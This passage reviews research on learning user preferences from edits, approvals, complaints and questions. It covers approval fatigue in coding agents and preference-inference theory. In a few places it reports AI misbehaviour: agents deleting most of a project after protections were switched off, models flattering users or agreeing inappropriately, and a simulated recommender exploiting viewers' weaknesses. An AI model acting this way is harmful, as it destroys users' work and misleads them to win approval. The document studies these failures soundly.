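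However, developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful when approving the agent's actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who edits code carefully has also read the commands they approved. Many developers also found supervision itself tiring, with 63% of the full group rating at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

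Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. A system that learns from approvals gets no rejections from these sessions, no matter how many actions the user would have objected to.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval request hadn't made clear what the action would do. One user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, but the setting stayed off for the next job, and the agent deleted 90% of the project. Because the paper includes only reports of misuse, its counts can't show how common it is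 to turn off approval or how often this leads to harm.

### Earned trust as an alternative explanation

Fewer checks might also mean that users have learned to trust an agent that works well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best evidence for this, from usage records of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

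Anthropic's own staff needed to step in less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less once it has performed reliably.

The gain-and-effort model explains why this can be reasonable. Suppose approving a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as having to read one. Reading every request is then worthwhile only if more than one in 1,000 is harmful. A user who has seen thousands of harmless requests may sensibly stop reading them, and will then miss a harmful one that someone has planted.

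The usage records are inconclusive, though. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the auto-approval rate among those who remained even if nobody changed their habits. Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of attention, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while a user who lets it run has to interrupt. In Anthropic's classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Counting every interruption as a rejection of the agent's work would therefore misclassify many of them.

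Some of Wu and colleagues' results fit poorly with the trust explanation. If developers were deliberately replacing one kind of oversight with another, those who gave agents more freedom should have used more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. They tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard and found no significant association in any. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

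People also ask for more control than they use. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants who could set standing rules chose "ask me" for most of them. Yet a participant had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Participants who fully trusted the agent would have had little reason to choose "ask me".

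Trust and fatigue probably both contribute, and a planted fault can't distinguish them because a trusting user and a tired one may both miss it. It would help to vary how many requests people see before the fault, especially if the number is assigned at random. If people with equal prior experience of the agent miss more faults after a long series of requests than after a short one, fatigue or habit is more likely than trust to be the cause.

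Why a user approves a command without reading it matters less for learning preferences than for deciding when to ask. Whatever the reason, the user hasn't expressed a preference about that command. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as sufficient evidence that the user wants the same decision made for them in future. When deciding when to ask, well-founded trust is a reason to ask less often, while fatigue is a reason to save requests for the actions that most need a decision.

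## Whether there is a settled preference behind the reaction

In the examples so far, each user has a settled preference, such as for emails of 150 words, but expresses it inaccurately. An assistant sees only what users do, so it has to infer both what they want and how their actions depart from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both, however much of it the assistant sees.

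### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose a user sends the draft to Sam with the polite opener still in it. A user who read the draft and liked it would do this, but so would one who wanted the opener gone and was in too much of a hurry to read the draft. Both take the same action, although they want different things and only the second makes an error.

Armstrong and Mindermann write R for a person's goal and π for the person's behaviour in every possible situation. A "planner" p turns the goal into behaviour, with all the person's good sense, haste and bad habits built in. An explanation fits if

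p(R) = π

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. A planner here is a way of turning goals into behaviour. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce the observed behaviour regardless. A user who leaves an assistant's opening lines in a draft could therefore want them, hate them or care only about the font.

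Seeing the user in more situations may not be enough to show whether they have a settled preference. For example, if the assistant learns that a user deletes openers when they have plenty of time but leaves them in when rushed, at least three explanations could still account for the pattern.

| What the user wants | Where the user errs |
|---|---|
| No opener, ever | In a rush, by leaving it in |
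| No opener in a leisurely email, but one to soften a hasty email | Nowhere |
| An opener, always | With time to spare, by fussing over the text |

All three predict the same deletions on every future occasion, so no further observation can separate them. The tests for tiredness have a similar problem. If a user edits a draft in the morning that they would have left alone the night before, that shows they behave differently when rested. To call the evening behaviour a lapse, the assistant has to assume that the rested user's judgement is the one that counts.

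Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help separate a person's goal from their planner, which is how they choose actions given a goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. One of the shortest descriptions is a perfectly rational person whose only goal is to do whatever they in fact do. Another is a person with no goal at all. Reversing both the goal and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and always picks the worst option, adds almost nothing to the length. The realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify when and how much the person errs, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and don't prove it.

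The result doesn't rule out learning what people want. People regularly guess each other's wishes, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that don't come from observation. An assistant also needs such assumptions to infer what a user wants.

### What breaks the tie

| Assumption | What the unedited opener then means | Cost |
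|---|---|---|
| People do what they want | The user wants it | Every lapse becomes a preference |
| Errors are random | The user probably wants it, and more surely with each email | Errors that lean one way become firm preferences |
| Errors follow a known pattern, such as missing things in a rush | It depends how rushed the user was | Someone has to measure the pattern for this user |
| The wish stays the same while attention varies | Edits made with time to spare decide the matter | The assistant misses wishes that do change with the situation |
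| The user's view on reflection counts | The user's word decides the matter | The answer can change with how and when someone asks |

The second assumption is the most common in practice, and the exponential choice rule is one version of it. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model that makes this assumption, and so treats a smoker's repeated failures to quit as random, may infer that the smoker truly prefers to smoke.

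The third assumption looks the most scientific, but it requires a lot of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A model has to include this effect, account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how strong it is for a particular person.

A model of a user's errors is also risky. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a system that recommends one video a day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. The chance of success depended equally on how well the video suited the user's preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliff-hangers, suited the user's weaknesses. A system that knew both got users to finish 77% of its videos but left them worse off than if they had done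 something else. One that chose only by preference got them to finish about 46% and left them better off. These results follow largely from the simulation's design, but an assistant that learns to minimise editing has a similar incentive, because a draft whose faults the user never notices scores as well as one the user likes.

Evidence about how the user reached a decision can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker either to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. If she worked out the odds from her cards, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confident manner that he had the better hand and called anyway, she wants him to win. Similarly, a record that the user never scrolled down to a paragraph would weaken the case that they approved of it. This still requires an assumption about what the record means, but a much safer one than assuming that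 every unedited draft is what the user wanted.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a goal, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that paid raters always have one. They sort raters' answers into four kinds. Some answers reflect a genuine preference. Others are "non-attitudes", given by raters who have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, or "constructed preferences", which raters put together on the spot from whatever stands out. The fourth kind reflects a fault in the measurement, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale.

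To tell them apart, they propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer

- to the same item at another time,
- to the same question in other words,
- to the same options in another order, and
- to different items that involve the same value.

Some raters are very inconsistent. One scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points, while 70.8% were within 15.

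Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which a rater had given identical content clearly different scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement faults and one a genuine but unsettled preference. They looked only at inconsistent scores, so these counts can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classifications also depend on their own view of what people could care about. They classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. But raters in this dataset scored up to four answers to the same opening message, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other answers.

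Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but that figure appears to include requests whose verdict changed when the consistent raters were left out instead. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 of 150, which appears to be the source of the 18.6%. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline requests, on which a few votes can easily change the majority.

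"Inconsistent" here describes raters whose scores varied a lot among requests on the same theme, compared with random selections of their own scores. A rater who separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme could count as inconsistent. This might partly explain why the more consistent raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, since someone who considers everything on a theme serious will give high scores that vary little. Most raters' scores varied less within themes than they would by chance, so the ratings do contain real opinions.

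People can also adopt an opinion after making a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 raters chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had turned down instead. The raters did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised features found only in the rejected answer. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it.

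### Raters and people with their own work to do

Non-attitudes are probably less of a problem for edits than for ratings. A rater has to give the greeting some score, whereas a user who doesn't care how an email to Sam opens can leave the opening alone. Non-attitudes should therefore appear mostly among the non-edits, which many systems count as approval. They should also appear wherever an assistant requires an answer, for instance by asking the user to pick one of two drafts before continuing.

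Users may form a preference only when they react to a draft. Someone who has never thought about bullet points may receive an email draft full of them and delete them because it looks too formal that day. The deletion reflects a real reaction, but it doesn't show that the user had a view on bullet points beforehand or will have the same one next week.

Wu's raters read unfamiliar text that didn't matter to them, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side. People should recognise their own work more easily. But Wu cites earlier experiments that reversed people's answers to moral questions, and participants noticed only a third to a half of the changes at the time. So having a stake in the matter helps, but it doesn't guarantee that people will recognise their own views.

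### Is behaviour the better guide?

If people can't reliably say why they choose something, an assistant might do better to watch their choices than to ask for their reasons. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* firmly favors using revealed preferences.

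The study asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a technology company. An AI model wrote 16 email scenarios, one for every combination of urgent or not, laborious or quick, important sender or not, and routine or new. Each participant saw 15 pairs and chose the email in each that they would rather have an AI draft, which gave 750 comparisons. Participants chose laborious emails more often (a correlation of 0.60 between effort and preference), while urgency made no difference on average. Yet participants put urgency first when they were asked afterwards to rank the four factors.

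The researchers then compared rules for predicting the choices.

| Rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common answer | – | – | 55.2% |
| Stated preferences | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Behaviour | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

The gap between the stated and behavioural rules is about 27 choices in 750, and the comparison favours the behavioural rule because the researchers derived its weights from the same 750 choices they used to test it. The stated weights also exaggerate the difference people reported between urgency and effort. The average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, but the stated rule gives urgency a third more weight than effort.

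Participants may have been right about urgency. They wanted help with urgent routine emails much more than with urgent new ones. If urgency makes help more welcome for one kind of email and less welcome for the other, it could matter a good deal even though the effects cancel out on average. The interaction wasn't statistically significant, so this is only a possibility.

The choices were also hypothetical. Nobody saw a draft or sent an email, so the "behaviour" was itself a statement about an imagined situation. These choices could hardly show whether edits are a better guide to preferences than what people say, because none of the distortions that affect edits could arise.

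In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with real money at stake. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and faced 13 new pairs. An AI that had seen the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an AI with the written instructions predicted 71%. The AI needed only two past choices to predict as well as it did with the instructions. Much of the difference came from the difficulty of putting a preference into words, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices. The participants' own instructions worked better than their choices for a quarter of them, and people picked the method that worked better for them about half the time.

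Both studies measure success by how well a method predicts further choices. This tests whether the assistant knows the behaviour, π, but leaves open whether it has found the goal, R. The problem is most serious for the participants who gained most from the choice data, who tended to be people who might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under standard theory the preference shouldn't switch. If the switch is an error, the AI's score rose when it repeated that error. People disagree about whether the switch is an error, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds after reading an argument.

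The same objection applies to edits. If a user wants longer emails but never lengthens a draft, even perfect predictions of what they will send wouldn't reveal that wish.

A request such as "keep it short" is better evidence of what someone prefers than a statement such as "I value clarity". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people with their ratings of 29,347 AI answers. How people ranked broad qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict how much they rewarded length. But people who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Small amounts of behaviour didn't help much. With about six conversations per person, information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while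 a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11.

### Three things a user can want

A user's words and behaviour sometimes conflict because they can concern different things. A passing wish applies to one occasion, such as wanting to skip the pleasantries with Sam today. A lasting preference recurs across occasions and moods. A considered judgement is what the user endorses after thinking it over, and may include a view about their own habits.

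A person's habits, intentions and considered views can differ. Someone may write curtly for years and think on reflection that they should be warmer, or sincerely resolve to change and drop the resolution within days. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers, running from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values, all of which change, partly through the tools people use. A user who has received brisk drafts for a year may come to prefer them, and that preference would be real and lasting but partly caused by the assistant. Kanwal and Tran would judge such changes by whether people endorse them on reflection, among other tests.

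Lyngs and colleagues present a dialogue in which executives at an invented technology company argue over which of these should count. One would go by what users do and occasionally ask them whether they are doing what they most want. Another would minimise users' regret. A third doubts regret as a guide, since nobody knows how they would have felt had they chosen differently, and would rely on more experienced users or on experts. The first executive objects that it is disrespectful to override people's present desires in favour of ideal ones that somebody has inferred.

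If a user deletes the opener from an email that an assistant drafted, the email should go out without it, even if the deletion reflects only a passing wish. Hardly anyone in this dispute would disagree. But a passing wish applies only to that email, so it doesn't justify leaving the opener out of the next one.

An assistant can reasonably use a lasting preference as a default in later drafts, as long as the user can override it. Those who trust behaviour would require only that the preference lasts. Kanwal and Tran would also require some reason to think that the user would endorse it and that it isn't just a habit the drafts created.

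A user's considered judgement carries more weight when the user has expressed it than when the assistant has guessed it. The assistant can't infer that judgement from behaviour without assuming which behaviour is the mistake, and here that assumption amounts to a view of how the user ought to live. Even an expressed judgement may not be final. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study objected to AI making them seem more extreme, but they also endorsed paragraphs that did so.

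Suppose a user has said they want to be warmer to colleagues but keeps deleting the friendly opening line from the assistant's drafts. Each email should go out as the user edited it. If the user knew about this habit when they said they wanted to be warmer, the assistant should follow that statement in the next draft, because the deletions may reflect only what is quick. It should keep doing so until the user takes the statement back. If the user has never said they want to be warmer, the assistant should not try to make them so just because most people would be glad of it.

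## Separating lasting preferences from noise and bias

When the user deletes the opener from the email to Sam, the assistant has to decide whether to leave openers out in future. It can wait for more deletions, average over many conversations, ask the user, or vary its drafts and compare the edits. All four reduce the effect of noise, but only asking and varying drafts can also remove some of the bias, and both inconvenience the user.

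### Counting repeated deletions

Suppose the assistant starts out 20% sure that the user has a lasting dislike of polite openers. Suppose also that a user with that dislike deletes an opener 80% of the time, while a user without it deletes one 30% of the time for passing reasons, such as having just spoken to the recipient. By Bayes' rule, each deletion multiplies the odds of a lasting dislike by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67.

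| Deletions | Odds of a lasting dislike | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4.74 | 0.83 |

After one deletion, a passing reason is still more likely than a lasting dislike of such openers. If the user reads an opener and leaves it in, that is evidence against a lasting dislike. It multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.7, which would lower the probability from 0.83 to 0.58.

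Existing memory systems often act on much less evidence. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, agents later acted on their proposed arrangements in 43% of cases when the user had explicitly agreed to them. The rate was 31% both when the user had agreed implicitly and when the user had never taken up the proposal.

The table assumes that the deletions are independent. Three deletions in one thread with Sam may all have the same cause, and then they are worth only one, so the belief should stay at 0.40. For partly related observations, statisticians use an effective number

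n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, three deletions count as 1.5 and the belief rises to 0.52. This is a rough guide, since the formula comes from the study of averages, but it is better than counting every deletion in full.

The discount doesn't help against a bias that affects every email. If a mail program highlights the first sentence whenever a draft opens, so that one keypress deletes it, users who have nothing against openers might delete them 80% of the time, just like users who dislike them. Deletions would then be no evidence of a lasting dislike, and the assistant's belief in one should stay at 0.20. An assistant that still assumes users without the dislike delete openers only 30% of the time will be 83% sure of a dislike after three deletions and more than 99.9% sure after ten, even if all ten emails went to different people.

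Storing a preference with its context, as CIPHER does, limits how far such a mistake spreads but does not correct it. Propensity weighting does not correct it either, because it adjusts for drafts the user never looked at, and here the user looked at all of them.

An assistant can also wait before deciding whether a preference is lasting. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) describes a profile manager that delays an update when an event could mean a lasting change, a one-off exception or a preference limited to one kind of item. In its book-rating test, such an event occurs when a reader whose earlier ratings in a category average at least 4 gives a book there 3 or less. The reader may have lost interest in the category or just disliked the book, and the next few ratings are the best evidence of which. If a user deletes the opening line of a draft, waiting means they may have to delete it once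 or twice more.

Even a clear statement can leave doubt about what the assistant should store. In *HabitusMem* (2026), a simulated user mentions getting into jasmine tea and later buys some as a birthday gift for a sister. All ten of the system's memories recorded the gift correctly, but one AI checker accepted only one of them, while another accepted nine. The marking criterion ruled out any memory that presented the tea as the user's own interest, even though the user had earlier expressed that interest.

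### Feedback in logged conversations

Chat users often react with a follow-up message such as "make it shorter", and developers hold large collections of these messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two collections in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. WildChat users got to use GPT models for free for everyday tasks in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS users were mainly comparing models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

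With the researchers' best instructions, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback messages in these conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Some of these errors may average out over a large collection of conversations.

Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused. A developer who trains on praise would therefore reward this behaviour, and collecting more praise would make the effect more reliable.

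OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had restrained this behaviour. More ratings of the same kind would have strengthened the incentive to please. A stored user profile can also make a model too agreeable. Across 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), adding a matching profile raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement on medium-stakes questions from 22.3% to 29.2%. The rate rose from 28.5% to 46.0% for GPT-4o but only from 0.2% to 0.7% for Claude 4.6 Opus, so developers can evidently keep the effect small.

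Because of the trouble with praise, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They had a stronger model answer the original request again, either from scratch or guided by the complaint. Training on the guided answers helped with the short questions in the MTBench test, but not with the longer, more complex ones in WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints are useful but the usual way of measuring their value fails to show this. They took answers to 500 hard questions and used a model to plant four kinds of error in them, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code. Because they knew each error, they could check whether a revision fixed it. They also collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations, where no right answer was known. The table shows how often two models fixed the problem.

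| Model and data | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

They then gave an AI judge pairs of revisions, one written with the complaint and one without, in which only the first had fixed the problem. For the larger model's revisions, the judge preferred the one that fixed the problem in 54.6% of pairs with planted errors and in 34% of pairs from real conversations. A developer who relied on this judge could conclude that complaints make answers worse.

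The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. Another AI model assessed whether a revision had fixed the problem, and its assessments agreed well with human ones for planted errors (0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). For real complaints, it also assessed both revisions against a complaint that had been available when only one of them was written.

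The studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints improve a model's answers in general, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps to fix the fault it describes. Both can be right, and one of Liu and colleagues' results supports the reply. They used a reward model, which scores answers, to compare the stronger model's guided answers with those it wrote from scratch. On the LMSYS data, the guided answers won 48% of comparisons when the reward model's input included the complaint and only 19% when it didn't.

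Neither study shows that complaints reveal lasting preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which were just under half of the total. They discarded, for example, a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. That request is no use for training a model for everyone, but for a personal assistant it matters whether the user is vegan or was cooking for a vegan guest.

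### Averaging over one user's conversations

UPSHIFT, the method that Wang and colleagues use to turn changes in a model's hidden states into a direction for each user, keeps one person's feedback apart from everyone else's. It depends on an assumption about satisfaction. Let R be how satisfied the user would be with an answer, which nobody can observe directly. The assumption is that

average of [R(answer after the feedback) − R(answer before it)] > 0

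Feedback may fail in a particular conversation, as long as it makes answers better on average.

The change in one conversation can be written as

d = v + b + e

where v is the lasting preference, b is anything else that recurs, and e is particular to that conversation. Averaging over n conversations shrinks e roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 conversations leave a fifth as much of it as four do. They leave b exactly as large as before.

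Wang and colleagues' assumption, which requires every request to improve the answer, can hold perfectly for a user who asks for shorter answers but never for longer ones. But because all of this user's requests are for shorter answers, UPSHIFT would shorten even the answers that were already too short.

The experiments rule out some kinds of recurring error. Neither directions taken from other users nor reversed directions accounted for the gains. This means the result can't be explained by a change that occurs in everyone's conversations, such as answers getting longer as a conversation goes on, but it could still be explained by a bias peculiar to one user. The gain also appeared in a larger model, whose Elo rating rose from 1342 to 1592.

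The simulated users make these gains hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues built them from public LinkedIn profiles, which list people's jobs but not the kinds of answers they like. The language model playing each user had to make up those preferences, and another language model judged the answers using the same profile. Both may have relied on the same stereotypes about, for example, what an accountant would want.

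In a separate test, PrefEval, the conversation contains the user's preference, followed by a long unrelated discussion. UPSHIFT raised the share of correct choices from 78.4% to 83.6%, and the share of written answers that respected the preference from 68.8% to 76.4%. This shows that a direction in the hidden states can represent a preference, but in this test the model didn't have to infer the preference from repeated feedback.

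### What injected noise tests

Researchers can test how well a method works with unreliable users by deliberately corrupting some of the reactions. This is easiest with simulated users, whose true preferences are known. *PreferenceScene* (Noh, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses simulated users to test a system that designs rooms. Each user has hidden choices for ten features, such as the floor and the bedding, and responds to pictures of a proposed room with a few sentences and a score out of ten.

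After each of three rounds, the system revises its guess about all ten features, including those the user didn't mention. If the user says the room feels cold, the system may choose both warmer lamplight and a warmer wood. Its rooms matched the hidden choices better than rooms from five earlier systems did, even on features that were never mentioned. But because the system draws wide conclusions from each remark, one misunderstood remark can alter the whole room.

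The opener example shows what happens to a learner if a quarter or half of a user's reactions are random. We assume that when users react at random, they delete the opener half the time.

| Random reactions | Deletion rate with a lasting dislike | Deletion rate without one | Deletions in a row needed to be 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 3 |
| 25% | 72.5% | 35% | 4 |
| 50% | 65% | 40% | 6 |

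An assistant that knows how much noise there is needs twice as many deletions at the highest level, but it still gets there.

Now suppose half of the reactions are deletions caused by the highlighted first sentence instead of random reactions. A user with no dislike of openers then deletes 65% of them (half of 30%, plus 50%). If the assistant assumes a deletion rate of 80% for users with the dislike and 30% for those without it, its estimated probability of a dislike will increase over time whenever the long-run rate is above about 56%. More emails therefore make it more confident in the wrong conclusion about this user. With random reactions, the user would delete only 40%, and the assistant would eventually reach the right conclusion.

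A method that tolerates 50% random corruption can therefore still fail when the same amount of corruption leans one way. To test for this, researchers would have to simulate a biased user, for example one who cuts readily and almost never adds. A small bias may do no lasting harm when the assistant is choosing between two explanations. If only a quarter of the reactions were deletions caused by the highlighting, the rate would be 47.5%, and the assistant would still conclude that the user has no dislike.

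### Asking before acting and learning from corrections

Asking users questions can reveal preferences that their edits don't. A user who wants 150-word emails but never lengthens the assistant's shorter drafts can easily say yes when asked whether the emails are too short.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a method that combines questions with corrections. If a request is ambiguous and the agent's notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question before acting, such as which drink the user prefers. If it then brings the wrong thing, the user says so, and the agent changes its notes. In one example, an agent that has learned a user likes Coke serves it when the user is sleepy, then learns that tea is better at such times.

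Liang and colleagues show that questions and corrections deal with different errors. Over T requests, let a fraction γ be ambiguous and let the user's preferences change K times. The agent may ask k questions about each ambiguous request, each with m equally informative answers. Leaving out constant factors, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

K + γ T m^(−k)

If 40 of 100 requests are ambiguous, one question with four possible answers reduces the second term to 10, and two questions reduce it to 2.5. Questions don't reduce K, because after a change the agent's notes still contain a clear but outdated answer, and the agent needs a correction to find out that it's outdated.

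The experiment used 40 simulated users who wanted objects fetched or put away, and 20 who wanted help with shopping. The agents learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and took another test. The table gives the share of test tasks the agents got right.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
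|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory at all. Once it had written confident notes, it no longer treated the requests as ambiguous, so it stopped asking. Corrections accounted for most of the improvement, and adding questions made no clear difference in the household tasks after the change. Questions helped mainly at the start, when the agent knew nothing about the user and would otherwise have had to learn from mistakes.

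The simulated users were ideal in that they told the agent about its mistakes. In the shopping tasks, their feedback followed a fixed rule and even identified the feature that had made the product unacceptable. Real users correct a mistake only when it seems worth the trouble, so corrections are biased in the same way as edits.

The assistant should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the nuisance of asking. If a wrong guess is four times as bad as a question, the assistant should ask when it puts the probability of a preference at 0.40, because its best guess would be wrong 40% of the time. At 0.83, it should act without asking. But it will also skip the question if biased evidence produced the 0.83, so it should sometimes check preferences it rates as highly probable, especially those it has only inferred.

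People seem to want to be asked questions when the evidence about their preferences is unclear. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had annotators choose between possible replies in 500 dialogues across five languages. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, annotators chose a reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When later remarks had cast doubt on the preference, they chose that kind of reply only 8.5% of the time. Most then chose one that asked for information, checked whether the preference still held or offered several options. But the annotators didn't have to answer the questions, so they may have found them less tiresome than real users would.

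Eight language models behaved differently, and in the doubtful cases 59% of their replies mainly acted on the old preference. The models could usually pick a suitable reply from four candidates (82.4%), but wrote one themselves only 36.9% of the time. When told which strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of replies. The models can evidently ask, but don't do so often enough without being told to.

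### Varying the draft

An assistant can test a learned preference by occasionally ignoring it, which can also show when a user is tired. For example, after storing "dislikes openers", it might include an opener in a randomly chosen 5% of drafts and compare how the user responds to drafts with and without one.

| With an opener | Without an opener | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes it | The user sends the draft as it is | A dislike of openers |
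| The user leaves it | The user types one in | A liking for openers |
| The user leaves it | The user sends the draft as it is | Indifference, or not reading closely |
| The user deletes it | The user types one in | The wording matters, or the occasion does |

If the assistant never writes an opener, it can't tell the first explanation from the third.

Varying the draft can also separate what the user wants from the pull of the draft itself. For the user who trims 200-word drafts to 150 words, one draft length couldn't determine both w, the length the user would write alone, and γ, the fraction of the gap that editing closes. Two lengths can. Say that a 100-word draft comes back at 112.5 words. The drafts differed by 100 words and the results differ by 37.5, so

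1 − γ = 37.5 / 100

This makes γ five eighths and w 120 words.

This calculation gives the wrong answer for a user who trims long drafts but never lengthens short ones. If that user wants 150 words, they cut the 200-word draft to 150 and leave the 100-word draft unchanged. The formula then gives γ = ½ and w = 100, which is 50 words too few. The mistake shows up with a third draft of 180 words, which the user cuts to 150 although the formula predicts 140. An experiment removes a bias only if the drafts differ in a way that exposes it, so the assistant still needs some idea of which biases to look for.

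TRACE, a method from Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, builds testing into the learning itself. When a user turns down a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", TRACE treats this as a proposed requirement. It recommends several films that meet the requirement and adopts it only if none of the user's replies contradicts it. If the user objects to a wrong requirement with probability q each time, it survives m tests with probability

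(1 − q)^m

At q = 0.3, that is 17% after five tests and 3% after ten.

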